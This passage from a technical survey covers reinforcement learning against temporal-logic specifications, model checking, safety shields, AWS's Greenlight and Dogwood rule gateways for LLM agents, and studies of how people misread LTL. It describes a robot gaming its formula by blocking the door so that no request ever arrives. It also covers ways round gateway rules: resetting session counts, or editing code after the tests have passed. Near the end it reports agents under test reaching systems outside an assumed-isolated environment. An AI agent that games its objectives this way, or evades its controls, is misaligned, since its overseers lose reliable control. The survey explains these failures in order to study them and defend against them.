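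The designer could also forbid the robot from standing in the doorway. But the robot might then scare customers away by driving at them or switching off the lights, and the designer would have to anticipate every such behavior.

Another option is to judge the robot only on runs in which a request arrives. The blocking robot has no such runs, so it gets no score. But a robot that can tell customers apart could let in only customers with light parcels, which put no strain on the lift.

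Changing the labelling function works better. If "request" becomes true when a customer orders online, before setting out for the shop, a robot that blocks the door leaves orders unserved and violates the formula. This works whenever the agent cannot influence the triggering event, although a slow robot may still discourage people from ordering.

Finally, the designer could require that customers arrive at least as often as they would if the robot stood idle in a corner. The robot would then correctly be at fault if it blocked the door, but not if a rival shop drew customers away. However, a single run doesn't show how many customers would have come if the robot had been idle, so the designer has to estimate that number from data gathered under a different policy, which can be misleading.

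### Each policy visits its own states

Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, even if the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. A labelling function or model that is accurate in the states one policy visits may therefore be inaccurate in those another visits.

Suppose the robot detects requests with a camera, and engineers trained the detector on footage taken at the desk, where it misses 1% of requests. Under another policy the robot waits by the door, where the light is behind the customers and the detector misses 60%. One customer comes in each run, and the robot serves them with probability 0.95 at the desk and 0.9 by the door. A failure counts only if the detector saw the request, so the measured V is 1 − 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.9505 at the desk and 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96 by the door. The door policy scores higher even though it serves fewer customers. Because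 the optimiser searches for high scores, it will tend to find states in which the detector misses failures.

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has a well-known version of this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can compound. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits in T steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and J is the expected total cost, then

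J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so the probability that it makes any mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a state the demonstrations never covered, and from then on its cost could exceed the expert's by up to 1 at every step. The extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε.

For example, suppose that a robot copies an expert with ε = 0.001 and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The table compares it with a robot that recovers immediately:

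| Steps | Expected mistakes, no recovery | Expected mistakes, immediate recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

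If T steps are enough to decide whether a run satisfies a formula, mistakes after the first do no further harm, because the worst outcome is that the run violates the formula. The learner's V is therefore at most Tε below the expert's. Similarly, V falls short by at most Hε when the true environment lies slightly outside the set of a robust MDP.

Ross and colleagues reduce the compounding by training the learner on states that it actually visits. In their algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner visits, and the learner is trained again on these answers and all earlier data. If its error rate in the states it visits is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

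In the middle of a warehouse floor, u may be only a few steps. On the ledge, a wrong action can be irreversible, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. Collecting the data also requires letting a partly trained robot drive along the ledge. Engineers can update a labelling function in the same way, by labelling new footage after each policy change. This is safer because a person only has to correct the labels, and the robot doesn't have to try risky actions.

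### When the environment responds to the policy

People may also change their behaviour after seeing what the robot does. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this by letting the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Its examples are recommender systems that change how users behave and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians behave.

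Write V(π, P) for the value of policy π in environment P, and P_π for the environment that results from using π. Mandal and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, P_π), its value after the environment has responded.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in P_π, so that retraining on data from P_π gives no reason to change it.

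The stable policy and the policy with the highest average reward can be different. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. If it chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, for some small ε above 0. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a with probability ¼ gives ½ + ε/8, the highest possible average. But b then has a higher reward than a, so an agent that retrains in this environment switches to always choosing b and loses the extra ε/8.

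The definitions are for discounted rewards but also make sense for satisfaction probabilities. Suppose a robot must reach the desk within 20 steps and can take either of two corridors. It succeeds with probability 0.95 in an empty corridor and 0.8 in a crowded one, and customers gather wherever they expect to meet it. While the robot uses the left corridor, the data show that the right one is empty, so retraining sends it to the right. The customers follow, and the next round of retraining sends it back. Each time, the success probability estimated from the data is 0.95, but the robot achieves only 0.8 because the customers have moved. A robust MDP that allows for crowds in either corridor would at least give the correct guarantee of 0.8.

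Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution exists if the environment changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the agent's behaviour, which they measure by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. To prove that repeated retraining converges, they add a penalty to the objective that favours spreading these visits evenly. The weight of the penalty must exceed

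12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond. For six states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, this is about 530,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if each step pays at most 1. With such a penalty the reward hardly matters, and the agent mostly tries to spread its visits evenly. Retraining may also converge with a much smaller weight, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

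The theorem does not carry over to "always" and "eventually" over an infinite horizon, because of the jump in V at probability 0.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a class of models that can have infinitely many states. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier methods aim only for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and seeks the performatively optimal policy instead.

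Performative optimality improves on stability when discounted rewards express what the designer wants, but it may not for G(request → F served), which holds if no customer ever makes a request. A robot with a performatively optimal policy gets credit for all its effects on customers, including any that make them stop coming, so it has a reason to deter them. Retraining towards a stable policy treats the customers' response as given and provides no such reason, although the robot can still block the door if the model predicts that this will keep customers out.

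## Experiments that train agents from temporal specifications

Researchers also train neural networks to follow temporal formulas in simulation, and their agents often succeed in more than 90% of runs. Every simulated run stops after a limited number of steps, so these success rates measure only whether the agent satisfies the formula within that limit, even when the formula says "always" or "eventually" without a deadline.

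Earlier researchers mostly trained an agent for one formula at a time and saw slow learning as the main obstacle. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) attributed slow learning to random exploration, because an agent that acts at random in a large product of environment and automaton seldom finds a reward. They steered exploration towards actions likely to bring the automaton closer to acceptance. In newer experiments, researchers give agents formulas that did not occur in training, have no deadline, or are too coarse to learn from.

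### DeepLTL and formulas without a deadline

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) trained one network for many formulas. Their program translates a formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists the paths that lead into an accepting loop. Each path becomes a sequence of stages, with labels to reach and labels to avoid at each stage. For "blue and green again and again, never yellow", the sequence alternates between blue and green forever. In training, the agent gets random finite sequences and receives a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for reaching a forbidden label. Given a new formula, the agent follows the sequence with the highest learned value.

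Endless sequences do not fit this training, so Jackermeier and Abate cut each one off after a fixed number of loops. They also discount every step because they prefer an agent that finishes sooner, even if its probability V of satisfying the formula is slightly lower. Their agent can therefore pursue a formula that has no deadline, but they do not train it to maximize V.

They tested it in three environments:

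- LetterWorld, a grid of 49 cells with 12 letters, each in two random cells;
- ZoneEnv, where a robot drives between coloured zones in random places;
- FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping coloured regions.

The DeepLTL paper compares its method with LTL2Action, which gives the network the formula's syntax tree, and GCRL-LTL, which learns to reach single labels and plans a route through the automaton. Each method had 15 million training steps, five random seeds and 500 test runs per seed. On 16 formulas that a finite run can satisfy, success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for DeepLTL, from 0 to 1.00 for GCRL-LTL and from 0.07 to 1.00 for LTL2Action.

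For formulas such as G F blue ∧ G F green, Jackermeier and Abate report the average number of completed cycles per run instead of a success rate. DeepLTL beat GCRL-LTL, the only earlier method they knew of for such formulas, on all six formulas tested. On the hardest ZoneEnv formula, DeepLTL averaged 1.71 cycles and GCRL-LTL 1.31, which is weak evidence that either agent would keep completing cycles forever.

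### New formulas, robots and sensors

*SpecRLBench* has 19 variants of such environments, including a robot arm, and compares five methods with the same network sizes and 15 million training steps each. It tests them on familiar formulas, which resemble those used in training and have two or three targets, as in ¬(green ∨ yellow) U (magenta ∧ (¬green U blue)), and on new formulas, which have five. The table gives success rates on familiar and then on new formulas, over five seeds with 100 runs each.

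| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The new formulas are also longer, which could explain part of the drop. In the zones, successful runs on the new formulas took about twice as many steps. If the risk of failure per step stayed the same, DeepLTL's success rate would fall from 0.84 to about 0.70, close to the measured 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.85 for RAD-embeddings, well above the measured 0.69, so the novelty of the formulas probably matters more for that method.

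Many of the additional failures are runs that reached the 1,000-step limit. GCRL-LTL's violation rate in the zones rose only from 0.09 to 0.11, while the share of runs that ended undecided rose from 0.06 to 0.26. Those undecided runs would not count as failures under plain "eventually".

GenZ-LTL did best throughout. The same four researchers wrote *SpecRLBench* and introduced GenZ-LTL in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), so an independent repetition would be useful. GenZ-LTL plausibly succeeds because it shows the network only the current stage of the task, so a longer formula is just a longer list of familiar stages. It also treats forbidden labels as hard constraints.

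Success rates fell and violations rose when the robot was harder to control, had camera images instead of distance readings, or could sense only nearby cells, and when the zones moved. These tests used only familiar formulas. Because the robots have different actions, a network trained for one cannot control another, so the comparison measures how well each method learns with each robot.

Moving zones make the environment more uncertain, and limited sensing hides part of the state. But the benchmark does not vary the probability of any rare event, and its worlds are bounded. Some tests put several robots in one world but leave out collisions, so the robots hardly affect each other.

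For formulas without a deadline, *SpecRLBench* reports violations and the number of visits to accepting states. Its "response" formula for the zones is

G F blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)

The clause G F blue prevents the agent from satisfying the response clause by avoiding blue. However, it also makes the formula equivalent to the benchmark's "recurrence" formula, G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta). If blue recurs forever and green always follows it, green recurs forever too. Conversely, if green recurs forever, it follows every blue. The other two response formulas for the zones are likewise equivalent to their recurrence counterparts, so the two categories test the same thing. Their violation rates are accordingly similar, 0.32 and 0.34 for DeepLTL and 0.05 and 0.04 for GenZ-LTL.

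### Refining a formula that is too coarse

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, change the formula when an agent fails to learn it. Their program, AutoSpec, works with finite tasks that combine reaching regions and avoiding others. It represents a task as a graph whose vertices are regions and whose edges are short journeys, and a learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If an edge's success rate is too low, AutoSpec tries up to four changes in order:

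1. Shrink the target to the part that successful runs reached, and forbid places where runs failed.
2. Add a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Shrink the starting region to the part from which runs succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region in the graph.

Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined formula provably satisfies the original too, so a policy's V for the refined formula is a lower bound on its V for the original. But the refined formula may exclude good solutions. For example, AutoSpec may remove the far end of a target region that the agent could have reached but had not explored.

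In tests on a floor with nine rooms, shrinking the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, forbidding a dangerous passage raised it from 30% to 75%, adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%, and shrinking the starting region raised it from 40% to 80%. The gain from a smaller starting region is genuine if an earlier policy can learn to end in that region. If the environment chooses where the agent starts, the success rate rises only because runs from bad starts are no longer counted.

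On floors with 100 rooms and random walls and regions, AutoSpec raised the average success rate over five seeds from about 20% to 60%. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each edge in 1,000 runs and multiplied the success rates along the best path. The product is the correct overall success rate only if each edge's tests start where the previous policy leaves the agent.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On a fixed floor with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from near 0 to about 60% with the DiRL algorithm. With another, LSTS, some edges never had a successful run, so AutoSpec had nothing to base a refinement on. The experiments vary the layout and the formula, but not the size of any risk. A trap that catches one run in a million would almost certainly not appear among the sampled failures, so AutoSpec would not forbid it.

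### Learning from whole runs

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train an agent from labels and rewards computed from whole runs, without giving it an automaton. One network, the predictor, reads the run so far and estimates the probability that the run will later satisfy the formula. Another, the actor, uses the current state and the predictor's internal features to choose an action.

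These features can provably replace the automaton's state under two conditions. From the same environment state, different automaton states must lead to clearly different probabilities of success, and the predictor must estimate those probabilities accurately. Early in training, nearly every run fails, so the probabilities are all close to 0 and the first condition does not hold. After training, a simple classifier could recover the automaton's state from the features more than 99% of the time on two tasks with a four-legged robot.

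On one of these tasks, the robot shares the floor with a second robot, and the formula is

G F blue ∧ G F purple ∧ G(orange → F yellow) ∧ G ¬red ∧ G ¬collision

The average reward over five seeds was 0.0905 ± 0.0027, compared with 0.0724 ± 0.0216 for CyclER and 0.0566 ± 0.0328 for LCER, two methods that do use the automaton. The lead over CyclER is smaller than the spread in CyclER's results, so five seeds do not firmly establish it. Brozovich and colleagues report no success rates.

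In each 135-second run, the agent earns 1 point every time it satisfies the specification, and its progress then restarts. On this description, an agent that completes ten rounds and then collides keeps its ten points, even though the run violates the formula. The formula also never requires a visit to orange, so an agent can satisfy the clause about orange by staying away from orange, much as the robot in the doorway avoided requests. The average reward does not show whether the trained agents did this.

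A grid task required the agent to complete one errand n times and then another n times, for any n. No finite automaton can express this, because it would have to count without limit. The agent reached n = 9 with four of the five random seeds and n = 1 with the fifth. CyclER, using an automaton that counts only to 15, reached n = 2.

Success on this task depended on weighting each run by e^(10R), where R is the run's reward. With e^R instead, the agent got stuck at n = 1. The stronger weighting encourages the agent to build on rare successes, but it also favours gambles. An agent that maximises the average of e^(10R) prefers a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 2, and otherwise nothing, to a certain reward of 1. This preference could be dangerous where accidents are irreversible.

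### What a finite run can show

The experiments replace each temporal operator with something that an experimenter can record before the run ends:

| Formula | What the experimenter records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | whether the agent reaches the goal in time | whether a slow run would succeed later |
| G ¬hazard | whether a violation occurs before the end | whether the risk continues |
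| G F blue | the number of visits or cycles | whether the visits stop |
| F G blue | the number of visits to an accepting state | whether the agent later leaves for good |

GenZ-LTL's violation rate of 0.04 on recurrence in the zones is compatible with very different values of V. An agent that fails soon after the start in 4% of layouts and never fails otherwise has a 0.96 probability of avoiding the forbidden zones forever. An agent that runs a constant small risk at every step could also violate the formula in 4% of test runs, but it would stay safe with probability 0.66 in runs ten times as long, 0.02 in runs a hundred times as long, and 0 over an infinite run. Experimenters could begin to tell such agents apart by publishing when each violation happened and repeating the test with longer runs.

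Readers also need to know how long the runs are to interpret an average number of accepting visits. *SpecRLBench* gives a limit of 1,000 steps for the zones, but GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 accepting visits on "eventually stay in one zone forever". Those runs must have been longer, but the paper does not give their length. The averages also leave out runs with a violation. An average of ten visits could mean ten in every run, or twenty in half of them and none in the rest.

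### Connecting the benchmarks to the theorems

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, and each benchmark uses a particular set of environments, so good benchmark results do not contradict the theorems. The theorems also do not rule out a guarantee for a formula with a deadline, because such a formula is finitary. The known guarantee does not explain the good results. It assumes finitely many states, and with a horizon H of 1,000 steps and a tolerance ε of 0.05, the H³/ε² term alone in its sample bound is 4 × 10¹¹, far above 15 million.

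The theorems also don't imply that a method will fail on a given benchmark. LTL2Action's success rate of 0.01 on new letter formulas is not evidence for the theorems, since GenZ-LTL reached 0.94 on the same formulas with the same number of training steps.

To connect the two, researchers could put the door problem into a benchmark and vary p, as Yang and colleagues did for simpler algorithms. A robot in the zones environment would have to reach the blue zone behind a gate with the same two buttons, one to open the gate and one to jam it. The experimenters would swap the buttons between training runs but not within a run, so the agent could learn which button opens the gate only by pressing them.

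Suppose the agent may press the buttons 100,000 times in training. The earlier lower bound implies that every method must return a bad policy in more than 10% of training runs for at least one arrangement of the buttons if p is below about 0.000016. At higher values of p, the results would show how many more samples neural networks need than the minimum.

The experimenters could also measure V without waiting for the gate to move. If a policy keeps pressing and chooses the right button with a fixed probability θ, the gate eventually opens with probability θ. If the robot then reaches blue, the policy's V is θ, and a few hundred presses would be enough to estimate it. For small p, the usual success rate would barely differ between good and bad policies, because the gate would seldom open before the deadline under either kind.

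## Checks on trained policies and systems in use

An engineer who has a model of the environment can use a program to compute a trained policy's satisfaction probability V directly, instead of relying on test runs. This works even for a formula without a deadline.

### Computing V for a trained network

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for neural networks that choose their actions at random. They start from an MDP, a trained network and a PCTL formula, and proceed as follows:

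1. Begin at the initial state and query the network for the probability of each action there.
2. Add every state that an action with non-zero probability can lead to. Repeat from the new states until no more appear.
3. Compute the probability of moving from each state to each other one. For every action, multiply the probability that the network picks it by the probability that it leads there, and add up the results.
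4. Pass the resulting Markov chain and the formula to Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM.

In their example, the network picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state C with probability 0.8, and "down" with probability 0.4. The chain therefore moves to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any number of layers and neurons. It requires a policy without memory and a model with discrete states and actions.

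Gross and Spieker tested it on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. They also checked a simplified policy that always takes the network's most probable action, and the whole MDP without a policy, which gives only an upper bound.

| Probability computed | Most probable action only | Full policy | Whole model (upper bound) |
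|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: ever reach the other side | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the network's most probable actions never cause a collision, but the full policy is certain to collide eventually. This is probably because the network gives risky actions a small probability at every step and the formula has no deadline, so the probability of a collision rises to 1 over time. The result does not show how soon the collision comes. An engineer could prevent collisions by always using the most probable action.

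The full policy reaches as many states as the whole model contains, so keeping only the reachable states removed none for these policies, probably because the networks gave every action some probability. Gross and Spieker write that the whole model has more states and transitions, but in their figures it has only more transitions. Crazy Climber took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it to build the chain. At the same rate, a model with a million states would take about nine hours.

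### What the computation adds to simulations and theorems

Freeway gives one point per crossing, and the agent's average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.78, compared with a computed probability of 0.7. Chance alone can produce such a gap in 100 episodes. The computed value has no sampling error, which matters most for rare events. A simulation will almost certainly never show the slip of probability 10⁻¹² on the delivery loops from earlier, but a model checker includes it and computes a V of 0 for "never fall".

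The model checker finds this only because somebody put the slip into the model. A trial on the real floor might reveal a slippery spot that nobody modelled. Even the Freeway result applies only to a simplified version of the game, with fewer pixels and a chicken that stays in the middle column.

The impossibility theorems concern unknown environments, so they do not rule out checking one policy in one known model. For Freeway, the check also shows that the policy scores within 0.3 of the best possible policy, because no policy can score above 1.0. But a road with more traffic needs a new check, whereas a theorem applies to every environment that meets its assumptions.

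Engineers can also use the results during training. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and colleagues (2023) trained agents on FrozenLake grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells and used PRISM to compute the agents' probability of reaching the goal. Periodically, the researchers simplified the policy to always take the best-rated action in each state, then ran an ordinary model checker on it. If the policy failed, they used the checker's counterexample as a demonstration to guide further training. Agents trained without these demonstrations had almost no chance of reaching the goal, while those trained with them did much better, especially when the ice was less slippery. The paper calls the work preliminary.

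### Unbounded time with real-valued states

Gross and Spieker credit Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker's *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021) with the first method for proving safety over unbounded time for neural networks that control systems with real-valued states. The method encloses all the states the system can reach in polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. If the system can never leave the enclosed region and the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

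In one dimension, a polyhedron is an interval. For the steering robot from earlier, the interval from −4 to 4 cm is such a region if no push exceeds 2 cm, because 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. The enclosure may include states the system cannot reach, so the method can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but it cannot certify an unsafe one.

Finding the next enclosure is harder when a neural network is in control. Bacci and colleagues consider neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A program can describe each neuron with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable, then use a standard optimiser. Two layers of 64 neurons have 128 such variables, with up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Optimisers can often exclude most combinations without trying them, but Gross and Spieker report that methods of this family scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

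With normally distributed noise, no bounded region contains all the reachable states. Bacci and Parker moved from yes-or-no answers to probabilities in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method covers networks that choose actions at random and environments where each random event has finitely many outcomes. It groups states into regions, treats the regions as the states of an interval MDP, and uses samples to decide where to divide them further. Supermartingale certificates can also bound probabilities over unbounded time, in some cases even with normally distributed noise.

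### Shields

Checking a finished policy can expose a problem but does not fix it. A shield prevents some problems by blocking unsafe actions while the agent is running, both in training and in use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the approach. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action with a safe one. If it replaces an action during training, the algorithm has to credit the reward to the action the agent actually took, or the agent will learn from incorrect data.

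A shield needs a model of the environment, but only of the parts that matter for safety. For a delivery drone, the model must include buildings and wind, for example, but not the temperature or the delivery address. Engineers can therefore often compute a shield even when the full model is too large to compute the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, which may be too few for some real applications.

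For an absolute guarantee, the shield ignores the probabilities and assumes that an opponent picks the outcome of each action. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark any state in which every action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

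Suppose a drone is next to a building and the wind can push it diagonally. If it could hit the building whichever direction it flies, its position is dangerous. Marking all the dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action that leads only to unmarked states, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state always has a safe action, as long as the model is correct.

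The shield treats every risk the same, regardless of how likely it is. It keeps the warehouse robot off the ledge whether the probability of slipping there is 0.1 or 10⁻¹². If the robot can slip everywhere, including where it starts, no shield with an absolute guarantee exists.

### Shields that allow some risk

An engineer can make the shield permit small risks by choosing a horizon of h steps and a limit ε. The shield then allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. Könighofer and colleagues use a finite horizon because, over unlimited time, recurring small risks would make the shield almost as strict as one with an absolute guarantee.

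The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. In their example, an agent makes four moves and its total risk of failure should be at most 0.1. At each move it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at the first move because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield allows B again for the same reason. An agent that chooses B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

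On the warehouse ledge, with a slip probability of 0.001 per step, a shield with ε = 0.01 would allow every step as long as the robot could leave the ledge immediately afterwards. The robot could therefore stay there for 1,000 steps, with a 0.63 probability of falling. A stricter design also counts the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues consider this hard to compute, and overly cautious because it counts past risks even when they caused no harm.

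A shield of this kind can also run out of safe actions. For example, if ε is 0.03, an action might take a drone into open air with probability 0.95 and into a narrow gap with probability 0.05, where every action leads to a crash with probability 0.5. The total risk of that first action is 0.025, so the shield allows it, but a drone that ends up in the gap has no safe action left. The engineer has to define a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available, but none of these restores the original limit. If there is no safe action even at the start, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

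Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on simulated delivery drones. In one test, the shield was designed to prevent collisions with a second drone even if that drone tried to cause them. The shielded agent never crashed and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In the other test, wind could blow the drone off course with probability 0.05, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with the risk limit ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. The agents whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the one with ε = 0, which took a long detour around the buildings.

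Neither demonstration tests what happens when the model is wrong. A shield with an absolute guarantee does not use probabilities, so a wrong estimate of a known risk does no harm, but an outcome missing from the model can make the guarantee false. For example, if the model includes slips only on the ledge, the shield will let the robot drive over an oil patch in the middle of the floor. A shield that allows some risk also depends on accurate probabilities. If slips are three times as likely as the model assumes, an action with a calculated risk of 0.01 may have a true risk of about 0.03. Neither kind of shield can correct a camera system that misidentifies a person as a box.

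Shields are mainly useful for safety properties. If the requirement is "eventually reach the destination", a shield can stop a drone from letting its battery run too low to get there, but it cannot make the drone set off. Könighofer and colleagues note that such a shield can ensure success under additional assumptions, for example that the agent keeps trying random actions.

### Rules for agents that call tools

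Companies now use a similar mechanism for agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling tools, for example to run a command, change a booking or transfer money. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks each tool call against formal rules and blocks calls that violate them. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts the rules from company documents and records of past calls, and people approve them. Automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by mathematical logic, flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources the agent should not reach. The rules run outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot change them.

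This approach does not require a model of how the language model decides. AWS argues on its security blog that policies have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Like an absolute shield, the approach blocks any call that breaks a rule, however likely the agent was to attempt it.

Greenlight deploys its rules to AWS's AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox for agents. Both accept rules in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026. Greenlight can presumably use all the gateway rules described in AWS's *Temporal policies*, although that document doesn't mention Greenlight. These rules can require that an event happened earlier or that a condition has held since some event, and they can limit counts and totals. Each condition covers at most the past 24 hours of a single session.

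Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* gives an example rule that blocks an agent from publishing code unless the tests have passed within the last hour. This is a safety property, because any violation is evident as soon as the agent publishes. But the label "tests passed" only means the test command finished without reporting an error. An agent could run the tests, change the code and publish it within the hour without breaking the rule.

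InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes another such problem. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the requests arrive. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The two rules differ by one word, and someone testing them with one transfer at a time might never notice that they behave differently.

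AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls applies only within one session, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset the count by starting a new session.

Dogwood cannot yet express what an agent must eventually do, although InfoQ lists such properties among AWS's plans. Expressing them would not be enough to enforce them, because a component that only blocks calls cannot make an agent act. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports an example from Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, in which an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. If a flight is cancelled, obeying this rule means finding the passenger another seat, even though the rule is worded like a safety property. A gateway could instead forbid the agent to cancel a booking before it has confirmed a replacement, but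 an agent that never handles any bookings would satisfy that rule vacuously.

### What Greenlight's proofs cover

In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues for Greenlight on the grounds that small errors compound. He says an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. (The figure is about 37% if errors are independent.) Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule, and blocking a wrong call does not complete the task. Garman also claims that the logic proves an agent cannot break a specified rule.

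Bice gives a more careful account in Computertrends. If Greenlight finds a sequence of calls that breaks a rule, it shows the sequence as a counterexample. If it finds none, that is a proof, but only for the policies and the system the organisation has specified and modelled. It does not prove that the organisation chose the right rules.

Even that much may not be available for rules about past events. When AWS released Dogwood, its existing analysis tools could not handle conditions that depend on history, InfoQ reported. The gateway can still enforce such a rule at every call, but the engineer cannot learn from enforcement in advance whether the rules allow a forbidden sequence. Bice's description suggests that Greenlight analyses sequences of calls, but it is unclear whether this includes Dogwood's rules about history.

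Logs and incidents from systems in use can reveal what a model left out. One violation refutes a claim that something cannot happen, though it is little evidence of how often it will happen. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents being tested in July had reached real systems outside an environment assumed to be isolated. The case did not involve a formal specification, so it shows only that an assumption of isolation can be wrong.

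## Studies of people writing and reading specifications

The proofs and training methods described so far start from a formula that somebody has written. If that person misunderstood the formula, the agent will pursue the wrong task even when everything else works. Several groups have tested how often people make such mistakes, mostly with short formulas about coloured lights or simple games.

### Translating between English and LTL

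*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) was prompted by a research talk about robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience corrected it. Greenman and colleagues then gave people three tasks: translate a formula into English, translate an English sentence into a formula, and decide whether a given run satisfies a formula. In a preliminary round, 90 students in a logic course wrote and answered questions, and the researchers selected the most revealing questions for later groups.

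Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) collected over 3,000 more answers in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some of their questions concern LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. The table gives the share of wrong translations in both studies.

| Group | Published | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 2022 | 23% | 47% |
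| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 2022 | 15% | 28% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 2024 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners from the same course, after the lecture | 2024 | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students in a course using LTLf | 2024 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students in the same course a year later | 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on LTLf | 2024 | 20% | 34% |

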